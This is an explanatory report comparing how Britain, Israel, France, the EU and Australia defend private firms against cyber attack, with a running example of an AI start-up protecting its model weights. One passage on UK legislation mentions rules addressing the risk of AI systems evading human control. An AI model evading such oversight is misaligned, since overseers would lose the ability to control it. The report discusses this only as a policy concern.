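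Early Warning alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026. Without the total number of members, this figure doesn't show what share of them had a problem. To judge the service, one would also need to know how many warnings were correct, how many firms acted on them and how many would have found the intruder anyway. But the warnings are free, so the service could be worth having even if only a small fraction of them led a firm to an infected machine.

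### The threat in late 2026

When Horne launched the NCSC's annual review on 3 November 2026, he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He attributed this to AI now being able to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses in organisations at a far greater scale, rather than to new methods of attack. In a post the NCSC published on 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

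In the review, the NCSC said it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, which is evidence that AI is already speeding up the discovery of flaws. But Martin noted that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

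The NCSC's review describes China as the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK, and Russia as the most audacious threat. One of its case studies is an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's FSB security service. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power.

In a lecture in June 2026, according to RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May. He said the NCSC believed about 75% of them had links to state actors. The state share of all attacks on infrastructure may well be lower, because an intelligence agency may hear about more of the state attacks, while many victims of criminals call their insurer and a commercial responder instead. The figure also covers mostly power, water and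 similar services, so an AI developer can't use it to estimate its own risk of attack by a state.

### The £90 million package and the Cyber Resilience Pledge

In April 2026 the government announced £90 million to strengthen cyber resilience, much of it for practical support to small and medium-sized businesses. The money will go through existing government and NCSC schemes over three years, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*. That is about £30 million a year for the whole country, which is enough to subsidise certificates and advice but not to defend individual networks.

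The government also asked large companies to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, as SC Media noted in *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). Jaguar Land Rover was not among the first signatories, although a cyber attack in 2025 had cost it about £196 million directly and, in the NCSC's view, contributed to weak growth in the British economy.

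Officials wrote to more than 180 leading businesses before the launch on 7 July, and 60 organisations signed at the start. More than 230 had signed by November, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Signatories can now also refer small suppliers for free certification.

The promise about supply chains may matter most to a young AI company. If the company sells to a bank that has signed the pledge, the bank may insist on Cyber Essentials before it renews the contract, even though no law requires it, and the company can't easily refuse. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, called the pledge "the soft edge of a hardening policy position" in SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026), and he expects its terms to become law eventually.

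### Whether the state should do more of the defending

The NCSC does not run private firms' networks or monitor them continuously. If someone uses a former contractor's account to enter a start-up's servers, the start-up's own monitoring has to detect it. The NCSC might learn of the intrusion from intelligence or an outside feed, perhaps weeks later.

In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, Dan Jarvis (2026) defended this division of labour. He said that the government should set standards, share intelligence and provide support and guidance, but that no government could "substitute for the decisions" that each organisation has to make. This makes practical sense because only the start-up knows which of its 40 employees need access to the weights, or which server it can switch off without ruining a month's training run. A firm that expected the state to protect it might also spend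 less on its own security.

Yet in the same speech Jarvis called for national AI-powered defences, because people cannot respond fast enough to automated attacks. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had just found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* cites the NCSC as saying that attackers can already use AI to study a target and find a weakness in minutes rather than weeks. An alert that goes unread over a weekend does little to stop an attack that takes an hour. Jarvis argued that neither the government nor companies could solve this problem alone, since the government has classified intelligence and the companies have the engineers.

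The plan now has a name, Cyber Shield, and some funding. In May the director of GCHQ said that it should be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. In July the NCSC published an outline in which "red" AI agents would look for weaknesses in a system while "blue" agents defended it. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC accepted that parts of the plan need significant research.

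The October budget allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and the threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. Another £70 million will pay for a centre inside the NCSC that uses AI to find vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

Project DROMOS, a government trial of AI on its own networks, offers some early evidence. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where the AI found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. This suggests that AI can find faults at scale, but fixing them without breaking anything is harder, and so is catching a live intruder. The wider strategy, now called the National Cyber Action Plan, is late. The government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025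 and now aims for 9 December 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*.

Some security professionals think Cyber Shield addresses the wrong problem. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, told SecurityWeek that breaches mostly happen because firms fail at basics such as access control and patching. Michael Adjei of Illumio, another security company, doubted that organisations with old equipment and slow updates could defend themselves at machine speed. These are fair criticisms of any plan that neglects the basics, but AI agents could do some of that work, such as finding the eleven old accounts.

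Under the July outline, organisations would control the Cyber Shield agents on their own systems, so this scheme would not put the state in charge of firms' networks either. A firm would decide whether to let an agent in, what it could see and whether it could make changes without approval. An AI developer would need to be especially careful about these decisions, because an agent that can alter servers is another privileged account near the model weights, and an attacker who took it over would gain its access.

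It is also unclear when a developer could take part. The sectors that GCHQ's director named in May were energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, and the NCSC plans to test the system with government and critical sectors before it tries to offer anything commercially. The NCSC has invited the leading AI companies to help build Cyber Shield but has not so far offered to protect them with it.

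## Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the agencies beside it

The Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD) does work similar to that of Britain's NCSC, but it is a civilian body rather than part of an intelligence agency. Its head answers directly to the prime minister. The INCD shares this work with the domestic security service Shin Bet, the Defence Ministry, and small cyber units in other ministries. None of them has standing authority over how most private companies protect their technology.

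### From Shin Bet to a civilian agency

Israel began by having its security service, Shin Bet, supervise a short list of organisations. On 11 December 2002 a committee of ministers adopted Decision B/84, which set up a National Information Security Authority inside Shin Bet to set security requirements for these organisations and oversee their compliance. The list included banks, hospitals, energy and water companies, internet providers, the stock exchange and the airline El Al (Housen-Couriel, 2017, *National Cyber Security Organisation Israel*). Because the state listed individual organisations rather than whole industries, Shin Bet could have authority over one company but not its nearest competitor.

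In November 2010 the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked a task force of about 80 specialists how Israel could become a world leader in cyber security. The government put their recommendations into Resolution 3611 of 7 August 2011, which created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office. The Bureau opened in January 2012. It advised ministers and wrote policy but did not run cyber defences.

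On 15 February 2015 the government adopted two more resolutions. Resolution 2443 told ministries to improve cyber security in the industries they already regulated. Resolution 2444 created a National Cyber Security Authority to lead operational defence. The Bureau and the Authority together made up the INCD, and around the start of 2018 the government merged them into a single agency.

Shin Bet gave up much of its original role in 2017, when it handed most critical infrastructure bodies over to the new agency, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026). That audit examined how well the country prepared for cyber incidents before and during the war that began in October 2023. Some descriptions of the system are out of date on this point, including Shwartz Altshuler's *Israel is under cyberattack. Why are we still debating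 a defense law?*, which says that Shin Bet oversees critical infrastructure. Shin Bet now oversees only a minority of these bodies.

Eviatar Matania, who built the Bureau and the Authority, explained in an interview why they belonged in the Prime Minister's Office (Opall-Rome, 2016, *Eviatar Matania, Head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate*). He said that a cyber agency under an interior ministry concentrates on crime and regulation, while one under the national security establishment leans towards the use of force. He wanted an agency that would also consider the economic benefits of technology. Reporting to the prime minister also helped in disputes with other ministries.

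### Three layers of defence

The Israel National Cyber Directorate's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy in Brief* (2017) sets out the three layers of the doctrine that Matania's staff developed.

The first is *robustness*, an organisation's everyday ability to repel most attacks and keep working. Organisations do most of the work themselves, while the state offers guidance and incentives and regulates some of them. Matania compared it to public health, where the government supplies clean water but people have to wash their own hands.

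The second layer, *resilience*, concerns attacks that get through. The state does more here than in the first layer. It shares information about attacks, helps victims and tries to stop the damage from spreading to other organisations. The national incident response team (CERT) leads this work.

The third layer is *national defence*, a campaign against attackers with the determination and resources to endanger the country. The INCD manages the defensive part of the campaign among civilian organisations. The armed forces and intelligence services deal with the attackers, and the police investigate crimes. Matania put the boundary at "attacks versus the attackers" because defenders often don't know who is attacking them. A civilian team can block a connection without knowing whether it belongs to a foreign criminal or to Iranian intelligence.

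Matania said that the first two layers, if built properly, would deal with 95% of threats. He gave no data, and the figure is probably best read as a statement of priorities. Even if it were exact, it would not be very reassuring to an AI developer, because the other 5% would include the foreign intelligence services most capable of stealing model weights.

The INCD has since published a strategy for 2025 to 2028. According to Tel Aviv University's *Israel National Cyber Security Strategy*, the new strategy takes account of lessons from the war, attacks by Iran and its proxies on critical infrastructure and government websites, and their attempts to influence Israeli public opinion. These are largely problems of disruption and propaganda. A spy who copies a company's technology wants its systems to keep running normally, so defences focused on keeping services available may miss the theft.

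### Who protects whom

The State Comptroller's audit divides Israeli organisations into five groups according to who supervises their cyber security.

| Organisations | Approximate number | Who guides them | Must they comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Dozens | INCD for most, Shin Bet for the rest | Yes |
| Government ministries and their agencies | Dozens | The government's cyber defence unit | Yes |
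| Organisations under a sector cyber unit | Thousands | One of eight units inside ministries | Depends on the unit's legal powers |
| Vital organisations without a sector unit | Hundreds | Nobody | No |
| All other businesses | Hundreds of thousands | Nobody | No |

The INCD and Shin Bet check each critical infrastructure body against hundreds of controls and score it from one to five. Some sector units can give orders to the organisations they guide, some have only partial power to do so, and others can only offer advice.

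Defence companies have their own supervisor, the Defence Ministry's security directorate, known by its Hebrew acronym Malmab. A technology company that does no defence work will normally have little to do with it.

A 40-person AI start-up in Tel Aviv would almost certainly be in the last row of the table. It would be free to ignore the INCD's practical guide to protecting an organisation, *Defence Methodology 2.0*, and even the INCD's recommendations during a serious attack. It would probably not qualify as critical infrastructure, because the state reserves that category for computer systems whose failure could cause physical damage, very serious economic damage or loss of life, or interrupt a vital public service. The theft of the start-up's model would not directly do any of these things.

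The start-up does have to follow the security rules in Israel's privacy law, which requires every organisation with a database of personal information to protect it. Since August 2025, the privacy regulator has been able to impose fines of up to 320,000 shekels for each violation of these rules. This gives the start-up a reason to protect its customer records, but much less reason to protect its model weights, which a thief could copy without touching the customer database.

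It is less clear which agency would handle the start-up's human and physical risks. Shin Bet is responsible for countering foreign espionage in Israel, so it would investigate a foreign service that recruited one of the start-up's engineers. But Israel does not appear to have a public counterpart to Britain's NPSA, which advises start-ups on how to screen applicants and secure their premises. The INCD's job is cyber security. The 1998 law on security in public bodies also covers physical security, but only at the bodies it lists. The start-up would probably have to hire a private consultant for this advice.

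### The response team, the hotline and an attack on an ordinary firm

The CERT takes reports of incidents, investigates attacks and exchanges information with partners in Israel and abroad. Anyone can reach it at any hour by dialling 119. It works with companies directly and through sector centres, some of which monitor their industries for signs of attack. The INCD publishes general alerts and contacts individual organisations when it learns of an attack on them.

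In 2022 the INCD announced a more ambitious project called Cyber Dome, meant to combine data from many sources and use AI to detect and analyse attacks across the country in real time. The name refers to Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. Netanyahu had already used the same comparison for cyber defence, and Matania accepted it only as an inexact analogy. Radar can detect a rocket without permission from the people it threatens, but detecting an intruder inside a company's network usually requires data from that company.

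Suppose a foreign intelligence service logs in to the Tel Aviv start-up's servers with a former contractor's account. The INCD may learn of this first, perhaps because a partner abroad has found the start-up's address on a server that the attackers use. The INCD then contacts the start-up and explains what to look for. Or an engineer at the start-up may notice a strange login and call 119. The CERT helps organisations when an incident could seriously harm them or others, so its staff must first judge how serious this one is.

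If the CERT takes the case, it can ask for the start-up's logs, work out which tools the intruder used and advise on how to shut the intruder out. It can send the technical traces to other organisations, which can search their networks for the same intruder. Shin Bet may take an interest in who is behind the attack. But the start-up is responsible for investigating the break-in, removing the intruder and restoring its systems, and it will probably pay a commercial team to do most of this. The start-up can refuse to hand over its logs, for example because it is about to raise money and doesn't want investors to hear about the break-in.

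The start-up's security also depends on the company that hosts its servers. In November 2023 attackers hit Signature-IT, a provider of web hosting and online shops. Shwartz Altshuler writes that the attack disrupted IKEA's Israeli shopping service and systems at several other large companies, and that in some cases customers' personal information leaked. In 2025 another attack wiped client servers at a cloud provider, according to The Jerusalem Post. In late 2023 the state introduced temporary wartime powers that let it give binding instructions to hosting and digital service companies during severe attacks. The powers did not cover most of those companies' customers.

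Yossi Karadi, who has led the INCD since May 2025, wants to know more about companies' defences before an attack so that his staff can manage the response better. At present, a response team may have to learn how a network works while an intruder is inside it. The cyber bill before Israel's parliament, the Knesset, would give the INCD more power over essential organisations and digital suppliers.

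Karadi said that the INCD handled more than 26,000 cases in 2025, about 55% more than the year before, according to All Israel News' *Israeli cyber chief sounds alarm on AI-fueled cyber warfare threat* (2026). That is about 15 times the 1,727 reports that Britain's NCSC received in the year to August 2025, although Britain has far more people and companies. Israel faces unusually frequent attacks, but a gap this large suggests that the two agencies count different things. The total also doesn't show how many victims were ordinary companies or how much help each received.

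### The State Comptroller's 2026 audit

The State Comptroller began examining Israel's readiness for cyber incidents in February 2023 and later extended the audit to cover the war that broke out that October. The auditors finished the main examination in August 2024, did follow-up checks until June 2025 and published the results in June 2026. A Knesset subcommittee withheld parts of the report for security reasons.

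The auditors found that the country's leaders had paid little organised attention to cyber security. Decision B/84 requires the head of the INCD to report to the government every six months on the protection of computer systems, including those of critical infrastructure, but the INCD sent no such reports between 2020 and June 2025. From a decade before the war until June 2025, the security cabinet held only one meeting specifically about cyber security, in 2018. No national cyber exercise took place between 2018 and November 2024. The INCD answered that it was in constant contact with political leaders, including through weekly written reports to the prime minister's military secretary. Even if so, a report to one official does not replace a discussion among the ministers who decide on budgets and laws. Direct access to the prime minister, which Matania had valued highly, was not enough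 to make the cabinet discuss cyber security regularly.

The state of the sector units affected private companies more directly, and the State Comptroller found significant weakness in some of these units. Under Resolution 2443, even a unit with a large workload would have only five employees, and a unit with a small workload would have one. The INCD initially paid for these posts, then shared the cost with the ministries until the arrangement ended in 2020. Finance Ministry officials told the auditors that each ministry should now fund its unit from its own budget.

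The INCD also struggled to give the units useful intelligence. It removed sensitive details before passing on information, and sometimes so little remained that the unit could not use it to stop an attack. Before the war it gave them no intelligence briefings. In 2023 the heads of the units set up their own forum to share what they knew. The INCD set up its own in May 2024, two months after the auditors sent it their main criticisms, and has since held regular meetings.

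To see how individual organisations were coping, the auditors sent a questionnaire to 21 important bodies, including ministries, universities, local authorities and sensitive bodies under the INCD's guidance. They checked the answers against documents and met 11 of the bodies in person. Before the war:

- 20 of the 21 had at least one gap in their plans for handling incidents
- 18 had gaps in their analysis of threats and risks
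- 8 had chief executives who lacked the information they needed about their organisation's readiness
- 4 had no team, internal or external, to respond to an incident
- 2 had no system for monitoring security events, though both later said they had fixed this

Of the 13 bodies that had already suffered cyber incidents, five had only partly applied the lessons.

In January 2026 the INCD objected to this survey. It said that the 21 bodies were not a representative sample and were subject to different rules, and that the auditors had ignored compensating controls, which are measures an organisation uses to make up for a missing one. The State Comptroller rejected the objection, noting that the INCD had left out compensating controls in its own 2023 survey of hundreds of organisations.

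The INCD is right that nobody should apply these percentages to the whole economy, and leaving out compensating controls probably made some bodies look weaker than they were. But the auditors chose organisations that matter to the running of the country, and several faults are hard to excuse. An organisation that has no one to call when an attack begins is poorly prepared, whatever other controls it has. We can also learn little from the survey about start-ups, which the INCD does not supervise.

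Despite these weaknesses, neither the INCD nor Shin Bet knew of any cyber incident that had significantly harmed the Israeli economy between the start of the war and June 2025. The INCD did record hundreds of incidents in the war's first seven months that could have caused serious damage, but its records lacked details it needed to learn from them. The attackers began with influence operations and attempts to block access to services, moved on to deleting data, and by 2024 were concentrating on collecting information about people and processes in Israel. Such spying might never show up as harm to the economy, even when it succeeds.

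The State Comptroller recommended a national plan with a budget and deadlines, cabinet discussions at least every six months, and quick completion of the cyber law. According to The Jerusalem Post, the INCD responded publicly that the bill would improve the protection of essential organisations and strengthen the ministries that regulate them. The Knesset had approved the bill in the first of three votes the night before the audit came out.

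### One agency or several

Critics think the system has too many parts. Shwartz Altshuler calls it fragmented and complex, and points out that many businesses are not subject to any cyber defence regulation. The audit describes the confusion this can cause. Some organisations have to report the same attack to the privacy regulator, their sector unit and the INCD, while others don't know whom to tell. In one attack that hit several organisations, each had to repair its own systems, and no regulator coordinated the response. The INCD sometimes told organisations how to handle an attack without consulting the sector unit that was supposed to guide them.

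The Israel National Cyber Directorate's *National Cyber Concept for Crisis Preparedness and Management* was supposed to give everyone a common approach to a crisis. The auditors found that the directorate had not updated the document for many years and that it did not fully explain which agency had which powers. Five of the 21 bodies in the survey did not use it. A separate audit of emergency agencies and ministries also found poor coordination, according to JNS's *Cybersecurity gaps leave Israeli emergency agencies exposed, state comptroller warns*.

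There are still good reasons to divide the work. A transport ministry knows more about railways than a central cyber agency does, and already has a relationship with the companies that run them. Separating attacks from attackers lets the INCD concentrate on getting a victim working again while Shin Bet pursues the spy. It may also make companies more willing to ask for help. The 2017 strategy describes the operational authority as civilian and says it works mainly and openly with the private sector, which would be difficult for a secret service. As a result of this separation, however, the INCD depends partly on other agencies for intelligence and cannot always pass on what they tell it.

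*Guidelines for a National Cyber Strategy*, from the Israeli security think tank INSS, proposes that the government write one national policy framework and that each state body then write its own strategy to fit it. This would address the lack of common direction without moving every function into one agency.

A merger would leave many of the faults found in the audit unfixed. A single agency would still need enough staff, and it would still have no authority over an ordinary company unless the law gave it some. The State Comptroller praised the work of three sector units, which suggests that the divided model can succeed when a ministry takes it seriously. A merger would be more likely to fix duplicate reporting and uncoordinated responses, although a single reporting system could fix the duplicate reporting at much lower cost.

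Israel's long debate over how to organise cyber defence has mostly left out the people and premises of private technology companies. An engineer at a Tel Aviv start-up who receives a suspiciously generous job offer from abroad may not know whether to report the message to the National Cyber Directorate's 119 hotline or the sender to Shin Bet.

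## Laws that let the state order a private firm to secure itself

Britain's NPSA and NCSC cannot order a private company to do anything, and Israel's INCD has standing authority over only a few. Both countries have bills that would give the state more power over some companies, while France, the EU and Australia already have such laws. All of these laws and bills are meant mainly to keep services such as electricity and healthcare running, so a company whose most valuable asset is a file of model weights may fall outside them.

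### Four kinds of legal power

Cyber laws usually combine binding directions, which a firm must by law obey, with three other powers or duties. Take the start-up whose servers still have accounts for eleven former contractors:

- Under a *general duty*, the law tells all firms of a certain type to take reasonable security measures. The start-up decides what is reasonable, and may learn only after a break-in that the regulator disagrees.
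- Under a *reporting duty*, the start-up must tell an agency about a break-in, perhaps within 24 hours. It does not have to close the accounts.
- Under a *binding direction*, an official writes to this particular start-up and tells it to close the eleven accounts by Friday.
- Under a *step-in power*, the agency's own staff enter the start-up's systems and close the accounts, whether or not the start-up agrees.

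Under a binding direction, the state decides what the firm must do, but the firm's engineers carry it out and may notice a mistaken order before it does damage. Under a step-in power, outsiders who have never seen the system make changes to it, possibly during an attack.

### Israel's attempts to pass a cyber law

The INCD has sought a permanent law for nearly a decade. Drafts from 2018 and 2021 did not become law, and *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) counts the January 2026 draft as the third attempt in recent years.

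One difficulty was that the INCD wanted companies to report attacks quickly enough for it to protect others, but companies feared having to reveal trade secrets and private data. The other was a dispute within the state. When Gaby Portnoy became head of the INCD in 2022, he said he would finally get the law passed. In May 2025, just after leaving, he told The Jerusalem Post that it might be months away. He explained that the bill had grown to cover the whole country, so it had to give powers to each ministry, and that every security body had its own view of how things should work.

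After war began in October 2023, Israel adopted a narrower measure much faster. Ministers approved emergency regulations by remote vote, and the Knesset followed with a temporary law. During a severe cyberattack, officials could now give binding instructions to companies that provide digital or hosting services. Starting with these companies made sense because an intruder in one host can reach hundreds of its customers, as the attack on the web host Signature-IT showed.

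The permanent bill is much broader. The government published a draft on 22 January 2026, and the Knesset approved a revised text on 8 June in the first of three votes. Both versions give every organisation in the country a general duty to protect itself, and add stricter duties for an *essential organisation*, a body whose failure would harm the public. All government bodies count as essential. For the rest, the January draft set thresholds, which the legal directory Chambers summarises:

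| Sector | Examples of who would count as essential |
|---|---|
| Communications | Providers with at least 200,000 subscribers or end users |
| Health | Hospitals and health funds |
| Water | Water corporations with at least 250,000 users |
| Local government | Authorities with at least 90,000 residents |
| Food retail | Chains with at least 4% of national food sales |
| Digital and hosting services | Firms that offer a listed service and have 50 employees, turnover of 40 million shekels, or a government or approved defence customer |

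The listed digital services include cloud computing, data centres, managed security, social networks and software that other organisations use to run their business. The Jerusalem Post learned that the reporting duty might apply to 400 to 600 organisations. That estimate looks low if the last row covers ordinary software companies with 50 employees, because Israel has a great many of them.

An essential organisation would have to report a significant attack immediately to both the INCD and its own regulator. According to Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026), an attack can be significant under the June text even if it interrupts nothing, for example if it endangers a major information asset or gives someone unauthorised access. An essential organisation would therefore have to report a spy who only copied its files.

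The June text also allows orders before and during an attack. The head of the INCD could order an essential organisation in writing to deal urgently with a weakness that could lead to a severe attack on or through essential organisations. During a severe attack, officials could order essential organisations, as well as digital and hosting providers that are not essential, to detect, stop or contain the intruder. In certain cases officials could also carry out defensive actions on a firm's computer data themselves, which is a step-in power. Under the January draft, a private firm might first get a reasonable time to deal with the attack itself.

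The two versions differ on which security standards a firm can use to show compliance. The January draft relied on parts of two international standards, ISO 27001 and 27002. The June text exempts an organisation from some duties if it submits a sworn statement and meets listed requirements, such as those in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls.

It is less clear whether the fines changed between the January draft and the June text. Ravia and Hammer put the maximum in the January draft at 300,000 shekels, while Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel Publishes National Cybersecurity Draft Bill* puts it at 640,000. The lower figure may have applied to only some violations. Gornitzky gives 640,000 shekels for most violations in the June text, with double fines for repeat violations. Ravia and Hammer say refusing emergency instructions could lead to two years in prison under the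 January draft. The June text makes company officers personally liable to a fine if they fail to supervise compliance. If the company commits an offence, the law presumes that they failed unless they prove otherwise.

Officials could not use personal data they obtain for anything except cyber defence, and would have to delete it within two years unless they had a specific reason to keep it. The INCD would report to the attorney-general and a Knesset committee at least once a year, whereas under the wartime rules it reported to them bimonthly. The Jerusalem Post says this is because emergency rules get less public debate and so need closer oversight. But the permanent powers would cover more firms and not expire, so annual reports seem too infrequent, at least for the first few years.

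The bill passed its first reading in June with no votes against and was due to go to the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, according to The Jerusalem Post's *National Cyber Defense Bill passes first reading during war with Iran*. It does not appear to have passed since. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset legislative blitz* describes four major laws from the final push before the 2026 election, and the cyber bill is not one of them. Israeli law allows a new Knesset to resume work on a bill after its first reading, so the next government would not have to start again. The January text was only a draft, although Afik & Co.'s *NIS1 NIS2* (2026) refers to its "enactment".

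### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK bill is closer to becoming law. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 to update the country's 2018 cyber regulations, and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In October the House of Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

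The bill extends the existing rules for essential services and cloud providers to data centres, managed service providers (companies that manage other firms' IT), and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. A regulated firm would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and a full report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Firms would also have to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems without interrupting a service. Data centres, digital service providers and managed service providers would then have to notify the customers probably harmed by the incident.

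A UK bill would let ministers give regulated firms binding directions on national security grounds. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes these as directions for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". As introduced, the bill set the maximum fine for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers, as Townsend (2026) reported in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*.

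The government has also started using the bill to address AI. On 12 October it said it would consider rules on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, and on the risk of AI systems evading human control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with details to be set in regulations after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting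 under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

These AI measures are meant to protect hospitals, power companies and the public from AI systems, rather than to protect AI developers from spies. An order to test a model for dangerous behaviour would not make its weights harder to copy.

### France, the EU and Australia

France has the oldest of these regimes. Since 2006 the state has designated *operators of vital importance*, about 300 organisations in 12 sectors, and it keeps the list secret. A military planning law of 2013 added cyber rules. The prime minister sets security requirements that operators must meet at their own expense. Operators must also report incidents and submit to audits by ANSSI, the national cyber agency, or by a company it has approved. In a major crisis, the prime minister can order them to take specific measures. A manager who disobeys can be fined €150,000, and a company €750,000.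 ANSSI can also place detection equipment on the networks of telecoms and hosting companies when it knows of a threat to public authorities or vital operators.

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, applies to far more companies. It covers firms in 18 sectors, generally those with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. They must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. National authorities can inspect firms, give them binding instructions and fine the most important ones up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to write the directive into their own law by October 2024, and France missed the deadline. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments that would lighten the burden on some mid-sized companies.

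Australia has the clearest step-in power, which the government describes as a last resort. Parliament added it to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act in 2021. It works in stages:

1. A serious cyber incident affects, or is about to affect, a critical infrastructure asset, and puts the country's stability, defence or national security at risk.
2. The home affairs minister concludes that no other regulatory system can deal with it, and authorises officials to demand information from the firm.
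3. If the firm is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident, the minister can authorise an order to take a particular action. The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
4. If an order would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, to act on the firm's systems itself. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

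The table compares the regimes. Israel and the UK appear as their bills would have them.

| Regime | Who is covered | What the state can order | Who gives the order | How a firm can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel (bill) | Essential organisations; digital and hosting providers in severe attacks | Urgent fixes, containment and disclosure; officials may act on data | Head of the INCD or authorised officials | Petition to the courts |
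| UK (bill) | Essential services, data centres, cloud and IT providers, critical suppliers | Measures to protect national security; fixes for breaches of duty | Ministers; regulators | Judicial review of ministers' directions; tribunal appeal against regulators' penalties |
| France | About 300 vital operators | Standing rules, audits and crisis measures | Prime minister, through ANSSI | Administrative courts |
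| EU (NIS2) | Mostly medium and large firms in 18 sectors | Fixes, audits and incident reports | National authorities | Comments beforehand unless urgent; national courts |
| Australia | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure assets | Information and specific actions; the state may step in | Home affairs minister's department | Limited court review, with no appeal on the merits |

### The developer or its data centre

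If our 40-person start-up were in Tel Aviv and only trained models, without selling anything yet, it would have the general duty to protect itself. It would probably not be an essential organisation, because training a model for its own use is not among the listed digital services. Once it sold access to the model as software, it might fall within the list, and a single government customer would be enough to meet the size test. The data centre it rents would very probably be essential already.

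In London, the bill would cover the start-up's data centre if its computing equipment can draw at least one megawatt, which a site that trains AI models would easily reach. The threshold is ten megawatts for a developer that runs a data centre only for itself, so the law could cover the largest developers because of the data centres they run. The start-up would get some protection from the operator's duties, because the operator would have to tell it about any break-in at the data centre that had probably harmed it.

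Smith points to another route, in which a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its AI model and a regulator decides that the model's failure could seriously disrupt an important service. This would still leave out a developer with no such customers, even if the theft of its model would be dangerous.

NIS2 comes closest to covering a developer directly. One of its 18 sectors is research, which includes organisations whose main aim is applied research or experimental development for commercial use, and that could describe an AI laboratory quite well. A start-up of 40 people would usually be too small, but one of 60 might qualify. Authorities normally examine firms in this sector only after seeing evidence of a problem, so a laboratory could be subject to NIS2 for years without an inspection. France could also designate an AI developer as a vital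 operator, since research is one of the sectors it covers, but outsiders would not know because the list of operators is secret.

Australia's act covers data storage and processing, but mainly where the customer is a government body or another critical infrastructure operator. It probably wouldn't cover a data centre that served only the start-up. The minister can declare an individual asset critical if it belongs to one of the act's sectors, so the government might be able to add a large training site.

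So in most of these places the law applies to the building or the cloud service before it applies to the developer. That helps if the intruder comes in through the host. But the host cannot decide which of the start-up's researchers may copy the weights, and may not know that the eleven old accounts exist.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for ordering firms to secure themselves rests on three premises:

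1. The harm from a successful attack spreads beyond the firm.
2. Too few firms protect themselves voluntarily.
3. The agency knows what to order.

The first premise is easy to support for infrastructure. The UK's budget watchdog estimates that an attack on critical infrastructure could temporarily raise government borrowing by more than £30 billion, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament* (2025). SCL also cites government research estimating that significant cyber attacks cost £14.7 billion a year, or about £190,000 per attack. This is weaker support because much of that cost presumably falls on the victims themselves. Among AI developers, the premise is much stronger for those whose models have serious military uses than for those with a mediocre chatbot.

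The evidence for the second premise mostly concerns ordinary businesses. At most about 4% of Britain's 1.4 million businesses with employees received a Cyber Essentials certificate in the year to June 2026, though some of the others surely have decent security without one. In Israel, the INCD had warned before the war that protection was insufficient in parts of the economy outside critical infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security*. This suggests that compulsion works, since critical infrastructure bodies already have to obey binding rules, but those bodies also get more of the state's attention, and the INCD wanted more powers when it gave the warning.

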